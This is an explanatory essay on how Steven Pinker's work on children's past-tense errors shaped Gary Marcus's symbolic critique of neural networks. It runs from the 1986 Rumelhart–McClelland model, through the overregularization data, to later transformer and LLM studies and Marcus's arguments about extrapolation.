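# Steven Pinker's influence on Gary Marcus and the symbolic critique of deep learning

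## The dispute over neural networks that Marcus joined, 1986 to 1990

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist known for research on how children acquire language and for popular books on the mind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is among the most prominent critics of today's AI. Marcus was Pinker's doctoral student at MIT, where he completed a thesis in 1993 on rules and exceptions in inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark such things as tense and number. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) traces his interest in AI to high school, when he wrote a program that he hoped would translate Latin into English. The program did not do much, but it led him to the literature on AI. Around the time he started college, the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* began a large shift in cognitive science, and one of its chapters started the dispute that he joined at MIT. *Overregularization*,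 a long paper by Marcus, Ullman, Pinker and colleagues (1990), used transcripts of children's speech to test that chapter's account of how children learn verbs.

The dispute was about how the mind follows patterns. A symbolic rule is an operation that applies to every member of a category, however little the member resembles known examples. The rule "add -ed to any verb", for example, works just as well on a newly coined verb. A neural network is a system of simple linked units that learns by adjusting the strength of its links. Nobody writes a rule into it, and it handles new cases by their similarity to old ones. In the 1980s researchers called this approach connectionism. Its present-day form is deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a deep learning system first trained to predict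 text. The network at the centre of the 1986 dispute was tiny by comparison. It had one layer of adjustable links and only turned English verbs into their past tenses.

English verbs make a good test because they come in two kinds. Thousands are regular and take *-ed*, while about 180 are irregular, like *come* and *break*. Young children often say *came* correctly, later start to say *comed* as well, and settle on *came* only after some years. Psychologists call errors such as *comed* and *breaked* overregularization. Children do not hear these forms from their parents. They also add *-ed* to made-up verbs, saying that a man who "ricks" today *ricked* yesterday. Most researchers therefore concluded that children had discovered a rule.

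David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered another explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They granted that rules describe how people speak, but doubted that the mind contains any. They used the analogy of a honeycomb. A simple geometrical rule describes its shape, but the shape arises from balls of wax pressing against one another, and the rule is not stated anywhere in the process. They cited a book Pinker published in 1984 as a state-of-the-art example of the view they wanted to replace.

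### How the network formed a past tense

The network received only the sound of a verb's stem. Its units could only record which properties a word had, so the properties themselves had to capture the order of the sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland cut each word into overlapping triples. *Came* becomes "word boundary, k, a", then "k, a, m", then "a, m, word boundary". There are more than 40,000 possible triples, and linking each one to every other would have taken about two billion links. They broke the sounds down into features, such as whether a sound is a vowel or whether the speaker makes it at the front of the mouth. Each unit stood for a run of three features, for example a consonant that stops the airflow, then a vowel, then another such consonant. This reduced the network to 460 input units for the stem and 460 output units for the past tense. Every input was linked to every output,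 which made 211,600 links, all starting at a strength of zero.

To produce a past tense, the program switched on the input units that matched the stem. Each output unit then added up the strengths of its links from the active inputs:

$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if input unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength, or weight, of the link from $j$ to output unit $i$. The output unit came on with a probability that rose with this sum:

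$$p(a_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{net}_i - \theta_i)/T}}$$

The threshold $\theta_i$ sets how much input the unit needs, and $T$ sets how much chance enters into the result.

The network learned from a "teacher", the correct past tense in the same code. The program compared the network's output with the teacher unit by unit. If a unit was off and should have been on, the program added 1 to every link from an active input and lowered the unit's threshold by 1. If a unit was on and should have been off, it did the reverse, and it left correct units unchanged. Similar verbs switch on many of the same input units, so a correction made for *walk* also changes the output for *talk*, which is how the network could handle verbs outside its training set. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, describe the design in modern terms as a linear classifier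 that predicts each feature of the past tense separately.

The active output units rarely specified a possible word, so for most tests Rumelhart and McClelland supplied a short list of candidates, such as *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved*. Another procedure then scored each candidate by how many of the active features it accounted for.

### Why it got worse before it got better

In training, the network first went through ten very common verbs ten times. Only two, *look* and *live*, were regular. The list then grew by 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, so 336 of the 420 verbs (80 percent) took *-ed*. The network went through the whole list 190 times.

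During the first ten rounds, the correct forms of the common irregular verbs grew steadily stronger. The new verbs entered the training in the eleventh round, and from then until about the thirtieth, forms like *comed* scored higher than forms like *came*. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on its 420 verbs. Its success with irregular verbs followed a U-shaped curve, as children's was supposed to.

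Rumelhart and McClelland showed the cause with a toy version that had eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern consisted of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular response was to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8. That gives 18 patterns, and they made one of them an exception with no swap. They first trained the network on just two patterns, the exception and one regular case. It soon got close to 90 percent of the output units right, because two patterns contain no regularity for the exception to violate. Then they trained it on all 18. In each round, 17 patterns now pushed the links towards swapping and one pushed them the other way, and after ten rounds the network was swapping the exception too. After 40 rounds it still got units 7 and 8 wrong for the exception more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right. Links change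 only when there is an error, so once the network got the regular patterns right, they stopped changing the links, and errors on the exception could gradually correct its response.

Rumelhart and McClelland tested the full network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It got over 90 percent of the sound features right, and the correct past tense was a strong response for 60 of the 72 regular verbs. It also produced *wept* and *clung*. But it gave no strong response for *jump*, *pump*, *soak*, *warm*, *trail* or *glare*, and one of its answers for *mail* was *membled*. Rumelhart and McClelland thought most of these failures tolerable, since children do not apply rules perfectly either. In a well-known 1958 experiment, young schoolchildren gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child can learn the past tense without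 working out any rule, or even realizing that one exists.

### Pinker and Prince's objections to the model

Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*. They called the model a tour de force and praised the precision of its predictions, which was rare in the study of child language. They then criticized the model in detail.

Some of the network's faults came from its code for sounds. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both break into the same set of triples, so the network would have represented them identically. *Slit* and *silt* sound similar but have no triple in common. A deeper fault was that the network used only sound. *Ring* and *wring* sound alike but have different past tenses, *rang* and *wrung*, and a device that maps sounds to sounds cannot produce two different outputs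 for the same input. Speakers can produce both because they store *ring* and *wring* as separate words in memory, each with its own past tense, whereas the network had no units for words.

As for *membled*, Pinker and Prince answered that every adult knows the past tense of *soak*. They argued that experiments with invented verbs underestimate what children know, and that in any case a theory of learning has to explain how children reach adult knowledge as well as why they make mistakes.

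Pinker and Prince's most damaging evidence concerned the training schedule. The network began to overregularize exactly when the share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 percent, so it can explain children's errors only if the share of regular verbs that children learn from jumps in a similar way. Rumelhart and McClelland expected such a jump because the most common verbs are mostly irregular, and a child whose vocabulary suddenly expands will meet many regular verbs at once. Pinker and Prince checked this against speech samples from three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development, and from a fourth child at the one-word stage. Regular verbs made up about 50 percent of the children's verbs before, during and after the start of the errors. Marcus and colleagues added that the usual spurt in children's vocabulary comes at about eighteen months, more than a year too early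 to explain the errors.

That 50 percent figure comes from counting each verb once. Regular verbs make up a smaller share if every occurrence of a verb, or token, is counted. Pinker and Prince reported 2.5 to 5 irregular tokens for each regular one in the speech of the children's parents, which means 17 to 29 percent were regular. Marcus and colleagues put the share at about 20 to 30 percent.

The linguist Geoffrey Sampson pointed out that the vocabulary count relied on small samples, which miss rare verbs. Because rare verbs are mostly regular, the true share of regular verbs, and its growth, could be higher than the samples suggest. This is a fair complaint about the figure of 50 percent, but it does less to justify the jump from 20 to 80 percent. Noun plurals support the same conclusion as the verbs. Nearly all English nouns are regular, including the common ones, so a child never goes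 through a period when irregular plurals dominate. Yet Adam said *feet* nine times, starting at two years and four months, before he first said *foots* at three years and nine months.

### Their claim about networks in general

A better network might still be able to learn the past tense, and Pinker and Prince did not think any of this ruled that out. In reply to questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, they wrote that they had never claimed it was impossible in principle and that they were asking how people do it.

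Pinker and Prince's broader argument was about explanation. They accepted that a network might carry out symbolic rules, much as circuits carry out a program, and that work on networks might turn up new kinds of symbols and operations. They rejected the stronger thesis, which they called eliminative connectionism, that networks would make rules superfluous in explaining the mind. They expected that repairing the model would mean building in such things as words, stems and endings, for reasons that would come from the theory of rules. They already saw signs of this in the 1986 design. To help the network generalize, its makers had deliberately blurred the code for each triple of sounds, but only at the edges. Linguistics gives a reason to leave the middle intact, since it treats the single speech sound as the unit that matters, but nothing about a network's units and links does. In a September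 message to an AI mailing list, Prince and Pinker (1988) wrote that "you can't have it both ways". One can study simple networks that make definite predictions and explain some things, or widen the class until it can compute anything and explains nothing without the rules it happens to carry out.

Kirov and Cotterell found that later networks escape most of the specific faults Pinker and Prince identified, which is unsurprising because many of those faults came from representing words with only 460 units. The argument about explanation is harder to test, because whenever a network succeeds, a defender of rules can say that it has come to implement them. Pinker and Prince saw this danger and proposed asking whether there is an independent reason for a network's structure or only one borrowed from the rule theory, but the two camps were unlikely to judge that in the same way.

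### Words and rules

In *Words and Rules*, Pinker proposes two mechanisms in place of the network. One is a rule that adds the regular ending to any verb. McClelland and Patterson, who oppose his account, define the rule in much the same way, as one that applies to any verb stem regardless of its meaning, sound or frequency. The other mechanism is memory, which holds irregular forms such as *broke*. If memory supplies a past tense, the rule does not apply, a principle known as blocking. An adult who knows *broke* therefore does not say *breaked*, but the rule covers verbs with no past tense in memory.

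A plain list of exceptions would not be enough, however, because irregular verbs come in families. *String*, *swing*, *sting* and *fling* all form the past tense alike, and people sometimes extend such patterns. Children occasionally say *brang* for *brought*, and most college students asked to guess the past tense of the made-up verb *spling* included *splang* or *splung* among their answers. No tidy rule picks out the right verbs. A rule that short *i* becomes *u* between two consonants and *-ng*, for example, wrongly includes *bring* and *spring* and leaves out *stick* and *spin*. Networks capture such overlapping resemblances well, so Pinker made the memory for irregular verbs partly associative, linking sound features to sound features as in the 1986 model.

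The theory was thus a hybrid from the start. In 1988 Pinker and Prince conceded that the network was good at loose analogies among irregular verbs. Two years later, Marcus and colleagues likewise attributed irregular verbs to associative memory and the rest to a rule. Marcus first held that neural networks describe part of the mind, and he later extended the argument well beyond verbs.

The theory still had to explain why children make the errors and why they stop. Marchman (1988), in *Rules and Regularities in the Acquisition of the English Past Tense*, challenged Pinker and Prince on both points. She had asked 38 children, aged three to nine, to finish stories about what happened yesterday, using 52 verbs, 40 of them irregular. Five-year-olds made the most errors, but they averaged only 36.8 percent. If children that age have just discovered a rule and apply it to every verb, they should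 get most irregular verbs wrong. Pinker and Prince had also said very little about what later leads a child to sort verbs into regular and irregular.

Marcus and colleagues took up an answer that Pinker had sketched in 1984. Memory sometimes fails, more often for words a child has heard only a few times. When the child cannot retrieve *came*, nothing blocks the rule, and the child says *comed*, but may get it right a minute later. As the child hears *came* more often, the failures become rarer, and the child does not need to reorganize their grammar. On this account, the errors should be occasional and fall mostly on verbs that the child seldom hears. In 1990 nobody had systematic figures on either point, so Marcus and colleagues counted the errors in the transcripts.

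## What Pinker and Marcus found in children's verb errors, and how it has held up

Marcus, Pinker and four colleagues published the finished count as *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992). It covered 11,521 past tenses of irregular verbs from the everyday speech of 83 children, and the median error rate was 2.5 percent. They calculated each child's rate by dividing the errors by the errors plus the correct irregular forms, leaving out bare stems, as in "yesterday I come". Errors affected most irregular verbs and continued at a low, fairly steady rate from the age of two into the school years. The transcripts showed no stage, of the kind textbooks often described, at which *comed* replaces *came*. The transcripts did support one part of the U-shaped curve, because children used irregular past tenses correctly for an extended period before their first error.

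Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, put the error rate at about 4 percent. The two figures summarize the same data differently. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, explain that the 25 children with individual transcripts had a median rate of 2.5 percent and an average of 4.2 percent. A few children with high rates pulled up the average, including a boy called Abe, whose rate of 24 percent was the highest. If every child counts equally, Abe alone raises the average from about 3.4 to 4.2 percent.

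The low rate mattered because parents do little to correct these errors. Marcus and colleagues quoted a child who said that her teacher "holded" the baby rabbits. When the adult asked whether the teacher had held them tightly, the child answered that she "holded them loosely". If children's grammar really allowed both *held* and *holded*, something would later have to remove *holded*, and parents' reactions are too inconsistent to do it. Children don't need that correction if *holded* is only a slip of memory.

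### From a failed memory to an error

A small example with invented numbers shows how the memory account works. Let $r$ be the probability that a child who wants the past tense of *come* retrieves *came*, which blocks the rule. Let $q$ be the probability that the child adds *-ed* when retrieval fails. Then:

$$P(\textit{came}) = r \qquad P(\textit{comed}) = (1-r)\,q \qquad P(\textit{come}) = (1-r)(1-q)$$

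Suppose $r$ is 0.9. Before a child learns the rule, $q$ is 0, and in 100 attempts the child says *came* about 90 times and the bare stem *come* about 10 times. Once the child always uses the rule when memory fails, $q$ is 1, and those 10 failures become *comed*. Hearing *came* more often might then raise $r$ to 0.99, which leaves about one error in 100. The child never says *came* less often than before. The errors replace bare stems, so they can begin without any change in the child's memory for *came*.

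The transcripts fit this sequence. Adam marked the past tense on 8 percent of the regular verbs that needed it before his first errors, and on 73 percent during the period of errors. The figures rose from 44 to 85 percent for Sarah and from 11 to 66 percent for Eve. The errors also faded slowly, as expected if memory improves gradually. Marcus reports error rates of 4.2 percent for preschoolers, 2.5 percent for first graders and 1 percent for fourth graders. Adults make such an error about once in 25,000 opportunities.

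Children also made fewer errors on verbs that parents used more often in the past tense, as the memory account predicts. This was true of 18 of 19 children, with an average correlation of −0.34 between parents' use and error rate. Adults can make the same kind of error with very rare verbs. Marcus and colleagues gave the example of *shend*, an old verb meaning "to shame". Most people would guess that its past tense is *shended*, but it is *shent*.

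### Tests against the network account

In Rumelhart and McClelland's network, the errors came from the pull of similar regular verbs, so *glowed* could lead to *growed*. Marcus called this the regular attraction hypothesis. It implies that children should make more errors as the number of regular verbs increases, but the 1992 data showed no such link, whether the team counted regular verbs in the parents' speech, the children's speech or the children's vocabularies. The regular share of the children's vocabulary grew more slowly during the period of errors than before it.

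Marcus and colleagues also tested the prediction that similar-sounding regular verbs attract errors, so that *heal* and *peel*, for example, would make a child more likely to say *feeled*. They scored each irregular verb by the number and frequency of the regular verbs that sound like it and found no correlation with errors. Similar-sounding irregular verbs did seem to protect against errors, as *ring* and *drink* might help a child remember *sang*. They took this contrast as support for their division between memory and rule. The evidence for protection is thin, however, because the correlation averaged only −0.08, although it had the expected sign in 16 of 19 children.

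Marcus also compared verbs with nouns. More than 98 percent of English nouns have regular plurals, whereas 86 percent of the thousand most common verbs are regular. If the proportion of regular words drives the errors, children should say *foots* more readily than *comed*. Marcus found no significant difference between children's error rates for nouns and verbs.

German is a harder test, because its *-s* plural applies to fewer than 10 percent of nouns and competes with four other patterns. In a 1995 study with Ursula Brinkmann, Harald Clahsen and Richard Wiese, Marcus and Pinker argued that *-s* is nevertheless the default. German speakers use it when they have no suitable plural in memory, as with names (*Thomas Manns*), borrowed words (*Kiosks*) and imitations of sounds (*Wau-waus*, for a dog's bark). Children add it to invented words more readily when the words sound unusual or an experimenter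 presents them as names. A rule can act as a default however few words follow it, but a network that relies on the most common pattern should not use *-s* as its default. Marcus pointed to 1993 simulations by Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman, in which a network failed to extend the regular pattern to new verbs when fewer than half of the verbs in its initial vocabulary were regular.

### Errors that a low average can hide

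The recordings behind these results captured only 1 or 2 percent of what the children said. Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, argued that such small samples hide long periods of frequent error. On the blocking account, a child who learns *ate* knows at once that *eated* is wrong, and afterward says it only when failing to recall *ate*. Maratsos defended a competition account, in which both forms seem acceptable to the child for a while and *ate* gradually replaces *eated* because it is the only one the child hears.

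An overall average cannot easily distinguish these accounts, because a few common verbs dominate it. If a child says 90 past tenses of common verbs with a 1 percent error rate and 10 of rare verbs with a 30 percent error rate, the overall rate is only 3.9 percent. Adam's overall rate was 3.6 percent, but his rate was 54 percent for verbs that appeared fewer than ten times in his transcripts, which made up 22 of his 53 irregular verbs. Marcus and colleagues had left such verbs out of some analyses because a single error changes a verb's rate so much. Maratsos replied that the average for the whole group of rare verbs is more reliable than the rate for any one of them.

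These verbs were not necessarily rare in Adam's speech, either. The researchers recorded him for about 45 minutes a week, and Maratsos guessed that a child talks for about 40 hours a week. By that estimate, the recordings capture about one-fiftieth of his speech, so if a verb appears in them six times, he may have said it 300 times. His error rate stayed high even after he first used a verb correctly.

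Abe's recordings were the richest. He said *ate* in the first month, but his errors on *eat* took many more months to disappear, and his errors on *come* never clearly declined. Of the 15 irregular verbs recorded most often, only *fall* showed the sharp drop in errors after the first correct use that blocking predicts. Maratsos found that Abe's record, which Marcus and colleagues had dismissed as chaotic, was fairly orderly after allowing for how common each verb was and how it sounded. A poor memory for words is also unlikely to explain the errors, since Abe was fluent, had a high vocabulary score and learned the regular past tense early. According to Maratsos, Pinker publicly accepted that blocking with retrieval failure could not account for Abe's data.

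Maratsos allowed that the theory could be rescued by supposing that it takes hundreds of uses before a child reliably retrieves an irregular form, but he noted that it would then make the same predictions as the competition account. He also did not think his findings favoured networks, because a system of rules can include competition between two forms just as a network can. In his view, children's errors no longer clearly supported either side.

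Maslen and colleagues then collected much denser data. They recorded a boy they call Brian for 330 hours between the ages of two and four, capturing 8 to 10 percent of his speech for most of that time. His overall error rate was 7.8 percent, but it reached 43.5 percent in one set of recordings shortly before his third birthday. He went on saying *comed* for almost a year while also using *came*. His mother said *came* 898 times in the recordings, which suggests that he heard it thousands of times.

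Brian also said *droved* in 10 of his 11 errors on *drive*. To say *droved*, a child must have retrieved *drove*, which should have blocked the rule. Marcus and colleagues had proposed in 1990 that a child may retrieve the form without the information that it is a past tense, and then treat it as a stem. Maslen and colleagues thought this might explain an occasional slip, but not an error that Brian made so persistently when he already knew *drive*.

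Their data also challenge the claim that the number of regular words has no effect on errors. Brian's frequent verb errors began at two years and ten months, a month after his regular verbs first outnumbered his irregular ones. His noun errors started three months earlier than his verb errors and were at first more common, as one would expect if the large majority of regular nouns influenced how he formed the few irregular plurals. But over the whole period, his error rate was lower for nouns, at 5.6 percent, than for verbs. Maslen and colleagues had to add other influences to explain this, such as the familiarity of the things that irregular plurals name, like teeth and mice. The timing of the verb errors also fits the rule account, since a child who uses more regular past tenses may have learned the rule. Brian is only one child, but his recordings show that the earlier samples were too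 sparse to establish that errors are always brief or that they follow the same pattern in nouns and verbs.

### What later networks learned

By 2018 neural network models had become much better. Kirov and Cotterell trained one on most of a list of 4,039 English verbs, of which 168 were irregular. It read each verb and produced its past tense one sound at a time, with no built-in knowledge of phonetics. On verbs it had not seen, it got about 99 percent of the regular ones and 28.6 percent of the irregular ones right. Those correct irregulars were only five verbs, and three of them were familiar verbs with a prefix, such as *retell*. A low score is desirable here because people usually treat an irregular verb they have never met as regular. All of the network's errors on unseen irregular verbs were regularized forms such as *throwed*, and blends like *ated* had disappeared.

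The network also alternated between right and wrong forms during training, much as a child does. It gave *clinged* after 5 passes through the verbs, *clung* after 11, *clinged* again after 14 and *clung* after 18. The mix of verbs stayed the same throughout, whereas Rumelhart and McClelland had changed theirs to produce their U-shaped curve.

Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, isolated this effect in a task without words. Small networks learned to reproduce a smooth curve, except that over one stretch the correct values lay 0.8 above it. About 15 percent of the training examples came from that stretch, and that share stayed the same throughout training. The networks' answers there first rose to about 0.65 above the curve, then sank to 0.43, and finally approached 0.8. The dip was largest when exceptions made up 2.5 percent of the examples and almost vanished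 at 40 percent. One of the four curves Sabatelli tried produced practically no dip. Fitting curves is very different from learning verbs, but the result removes one general objection by showing that a network can get exceptions partly right, get worse and then recover without any change in its training data.

It is less clear that networks treat new words as people do. Researchers test this with invented verbs such as *rife*, for which some people say *rifed* and others *rofe*. Kirov and Cotterell compared how often people produced each form with the probability their network gave it. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, higher than the 0.35 and 0.36 for a program that learns explicit rules. Maria Corkery and colleagues re-examined such networks in 2019 and found that the correlations varied widely, falling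 as low as 0.15 for regular forms.

In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) repeated the test with transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs. They trained small ones from scratch on the same English verbs. In the main tests, the models got more than 93 percent of unseen regular verbs right and between 0 and 22 percent of irregular ones, but their answers on invented verbs matched people's only weakly. When Ma and Gao trained the models on equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs in each round, accuracy on unseen regular verbs fell to between 62 and 75 percent. With 48 regular verbs to 129 irregular ones, it was between 52 and 61 percent. Ma and Gao took the difference in how the models handled regular and irregular verbs as a sign that they had partly learned the two categories. But Marcus's German argument would also lead one to expect the drop, because the German *-s*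 is a default that doesn't depend on being in the majority, while the models' default weakened when it lost its majority.

Neural networks have had trouble with German plurals. Kate McCurdy and colleagues reported in 2020 that their network gave the plural *-e* to about 80 percent of invented nouns, while German speakers used it for 45 percent. A year later, Verna Dankers and colleagues found that a network used a noun's length as a shortcut for predicting *-s*.

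Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2025), in *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, tested a stranger pattern. The Spanish verb *salir*, "to leave", has the stem *salg-* in *salgo*, "I leave", and in all the present subjunctive forms, but *sal-* in the other present forms. About 7 percent of Spanish verbs alternate this way, and neither sound nor meaning explains why these particular forms share a stem. In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers read sentences with two forms of an invented verb, such as *llutes*, "you *llut*", and *lluso*, "I *llus*", and filled in a third. The *salir* pattern predicts the stem *llus-* in the subjunctive, but the speakers used the predicted stem only 33 percent of the time.

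Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues gave the same invented verbs to transformers trained only on Spanish verb forms. The models chose the predicted stem in 43 to 49 percent of cases, depending on whether 10, 50 or 90 percent of their training verbs followed the irregular pattern. People preferred the regular alternative for every invented verb, whereas the models showed no clear preference or leaned towards the irregular one. Models trained with 10 or 50 percent irregular verbs were also more likely to use the irregular stem when an invented verb resembled a real irregular one, an effect the experiment did not find in people. In a 2026 companion study, the team found that transformers still failed to extend the pattern productively to new verbs.

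The models thus learned an arbitrary pattern from examples alone but used it differently from people. Part of the difference may come from the task, since the people saw whole sentences and the models did not. In a similar Italian experiment, where people only had to choose between two forms, about 60 percent chose the irregular one.

All these networks learned from lists of words. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied how LLMs, which are trained on ordinary text, turn adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary between the two. The team invented 50 adjectives of each kind and recorded which noun got the higher probability from GPT-J, a model with public training data. They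 compared its choices with those of two simpler programs that had learned from the same data. One inferred rules, and the other stored examples and chose by similarity to them.

Both programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for *-able* and *-ish*, where a rule and an analogy lead to the same answer. For *-ous*, the similarity program matched 70 percent of its choices and the best rule program 66 percent. For *-ive*, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. A further test used real words. If GPT-J formed nouns like *selfishness* by a rule, how often each noun had appeared in its training text should not matter. But for every ending, including the most regular ones, GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns. This counts against a words-and-rules division inside GPT-J.

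Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns. GPT-J matched the majority on 63 percent of the *-ive* words and GPT-4 on only 44 percent, although both did well on the regular endings. The team traced the mismatch to the models' sensitivity to how often individual words occur. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, GPT-J chose *pepulativeness*. Among adjectives in *-lative*, 88 form a noun with *-ity* and 27 with *-ness*, but the single word *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text. People seem to go by how many different words follow a pattern and give little weight to how often each one occurs. Both models are now several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

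The English speakers' choices also looked more like analogy than rule-following. The program that best matched them stored examples and chose endings by similarity to those examples, counting each word once. It matched the speakers' choices on 76 percent of the *-ive* words, compared with 72 percent for the best rule program. However, Pinker and Marcus based their case for a rule on regular inflection, which is a different part of grammar from these endings.

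## How Marcus turned the argument on deep learning and language models, 1998 to 2026

In his dissertation, Marcus compared children with networks that formed the past tense of a new verb from its resemblance to verbs they had learned. Adults can form the past tense without any such resemblance. In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a World Science Festival interview with the physicist Brian Greene, Marcus recalls Pinker's example of Boris Yeltsin having *out-Gorbacheved* Mikhail Gorbachev. People know to add *-ed* even though no familiar English verb sounds like that one.

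In the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus said that the early models made errors close to children's but in the wrong circumstances, which led him to study why networks succeed and fail. That work resulted in his 1998 paper "Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism", which addressed networks in general rather than only their handling of verbs. One reviewer accused him of a "terrorist attack" on the field.

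### Copying numbers

The paper's best-known example is a task that doesn't involve language. A network receives a number and has to output the same number, which is the identity function, $f(x) = x$. The numbers are in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. In the version in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), the training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. All of them are even, so the last digit is always 0. The trained network also copies even numbers it has not seen, such as 0110 and 1100. But when it receives 1111 (15), it outputs 1110 (14).

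The cause lies in how such networks learn. Backpropagation, the standard training method, changes the link from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_i\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of the sending unit, $\delta_i$ is the part of the error that the method assigns to the receiving unit, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last input unit is off in every training example, so $a_j$ is 0 and its links never change. The last output unit should always be off, so it learns to stay off whatever the other digits are. It has its own incoming links, and what the other output units learn about copying does not reach them. Marcus tried more hidden units and more layers, and neither helped.

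People see at once that the answer to 1111 is 1111. Marcus argues that they use a variable, a placeholder like the $x$ in algebra, and an operation that applies to whatever fills it. He holds that networks are good at interpolation, which means handling new cases that lie among the training examples, but not at extrapolation beyond them. Marcus himself links this criticism to his graduate studies of verbs. He told the World Science Festival that it was close to that work and that he had "kind of purified it".

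The network's answer is still logically consistent with its training examples, which fit both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy three digits, then write 0". The example shows that people and this kind of network make different assumptions when the data fit more than one rule. Marcus points out that the result also depends on how the units represent the numbers.

*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) turned the informal argument into a proof. A small example gives the idea. Suppose a learner sees the pairs AA, BB and CC, and never sees Y or Z. Let $\sigma$ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in the second position only, so that it turns YY into YZ. Many learners treat letters as arbitrary labels. If $\sigma$ relabels both the training data $D$ and the test item $x$, the learner's rating $R$ stays the same:

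$$R(\sigma(D), \sigma(x)) = R(D, x)$$

The training data contain no Y or Z, so $\sigma(D) = D$ and therefore $R(D, YZ) = R(D, YY)$. The learner has to rate YZ as highly as YY, which means it has not learned that the two letters must match. The proof covers feed-forward networks (those in which signals run only from input to output) with any number of hidden layers.

Other designs can avoid this problem. Many image-recognition networks use convolution, which applies the same links at every position, so they can recognize a circle wherever it appears. Marcus has acknowledged that this solves one class of problems similar to his own. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) applied similar reasoning to words. If swapping one word for another shouldn't change the answer, designers can build that symmetry into a network, which can then recognize a pattern in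 words that share no features with its training words. Transformers also reuse the same links at every position in a text, so the 2016 proof doesn't automatically apply to today's LLMs. The 1998 result holds for the networks Marcus tested, but how far it extends to other networks depends on their design.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that besides variables, the mind needs structured representations, such as one clause inside another, and separate records that track individual people and things as they change. He did not propose discarding neural networks, and the book's subtitle is *Integrating Connectionism and Cognitive Science*.

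### The infant study

Marcus wanted evidence that people have this ability very early in life. In 1999 he and three colleagues played two minutes of synthesized speech to 16 seven-month-old infants. Some heard three-syllable "sentences" with an ABA pattern, such as *ga ti ga*, and others heard an ABB pattern, such as *ga ti ti*. The test used new syllables, as in *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Infants looked towards the sound for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 showed this preference. In a second experiment, which controlled the consonants better, 15 of 16 infants again preferred the unfamiliar pattern. In a third, both patterns contained an immediate repetition (AAB and ABB), and all 16 infants preferred the unfamiliar one.

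The test syllables were new, so knowing which syllables tend to follow which could not have helped. Marcus and his colleagues trained a simple recurrent network on the same material. This kind of network reads a sequence one item at a time and predicts the next. It failed for the same reason as the copying network, since training had not changed the links from syllables it never received.

Connectionists soon produced networks that seemed to succeed. Alhama and Zuidema (2019) examine about ten in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network on 120 syllables to report whether each one matched the one before, reasoning that infants already have experience of language. The network later told the two patterns apart in new sentences, scoring ABA sentences at 0.004 and 0.008 and ABB sentences at 0.853 and 0.622. But it had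 been trained on both patterns and given the correct answers, whereas each infant heard one pattern and got no answers. Marcus objected that the teaching signal followed a symbolic rule, "if X equals Y then 1, else 0". Alhama and Zuidema reply that an outside signal does not make the network symbolic, although they doubt that infants receive one. Several other models had a built-in detector for repetitions. Alhama and Zuidema judge the debate unsettled after twenty years.

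The infant result is now in serious doubt. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650. The infants looked equally long at familiar and unfamiliar patterns. The data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no significant difference. The study used newly recorded natural syllables that are easy to tell apart in many languages, so it was not an exact copy of the 1999 study. But a close replication from 2022 that used the original syllables also failed, according to FORRT's *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

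Marcus cited the infant study for two decades as some of his most compelling evidence that people manipulate symbols from infancy. That claim has lost much of its support. The copying result does not depend on it, because adults plainly extend *f(x) = x* to odd numbers. Visser and colleagues also say their finding does not decide whether networks can explain rule learning.

### From verbs to deep learning

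Neural networks became popular again in 2012, when faster chips and more data made networks with many layers practical. That November, Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that they would struggle with abstract ideas such as "identical to" and had no obvious way to draw logical inferences. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) expanded these criticisms into ten concerns and traced many of them to the old problem of extrapolation.

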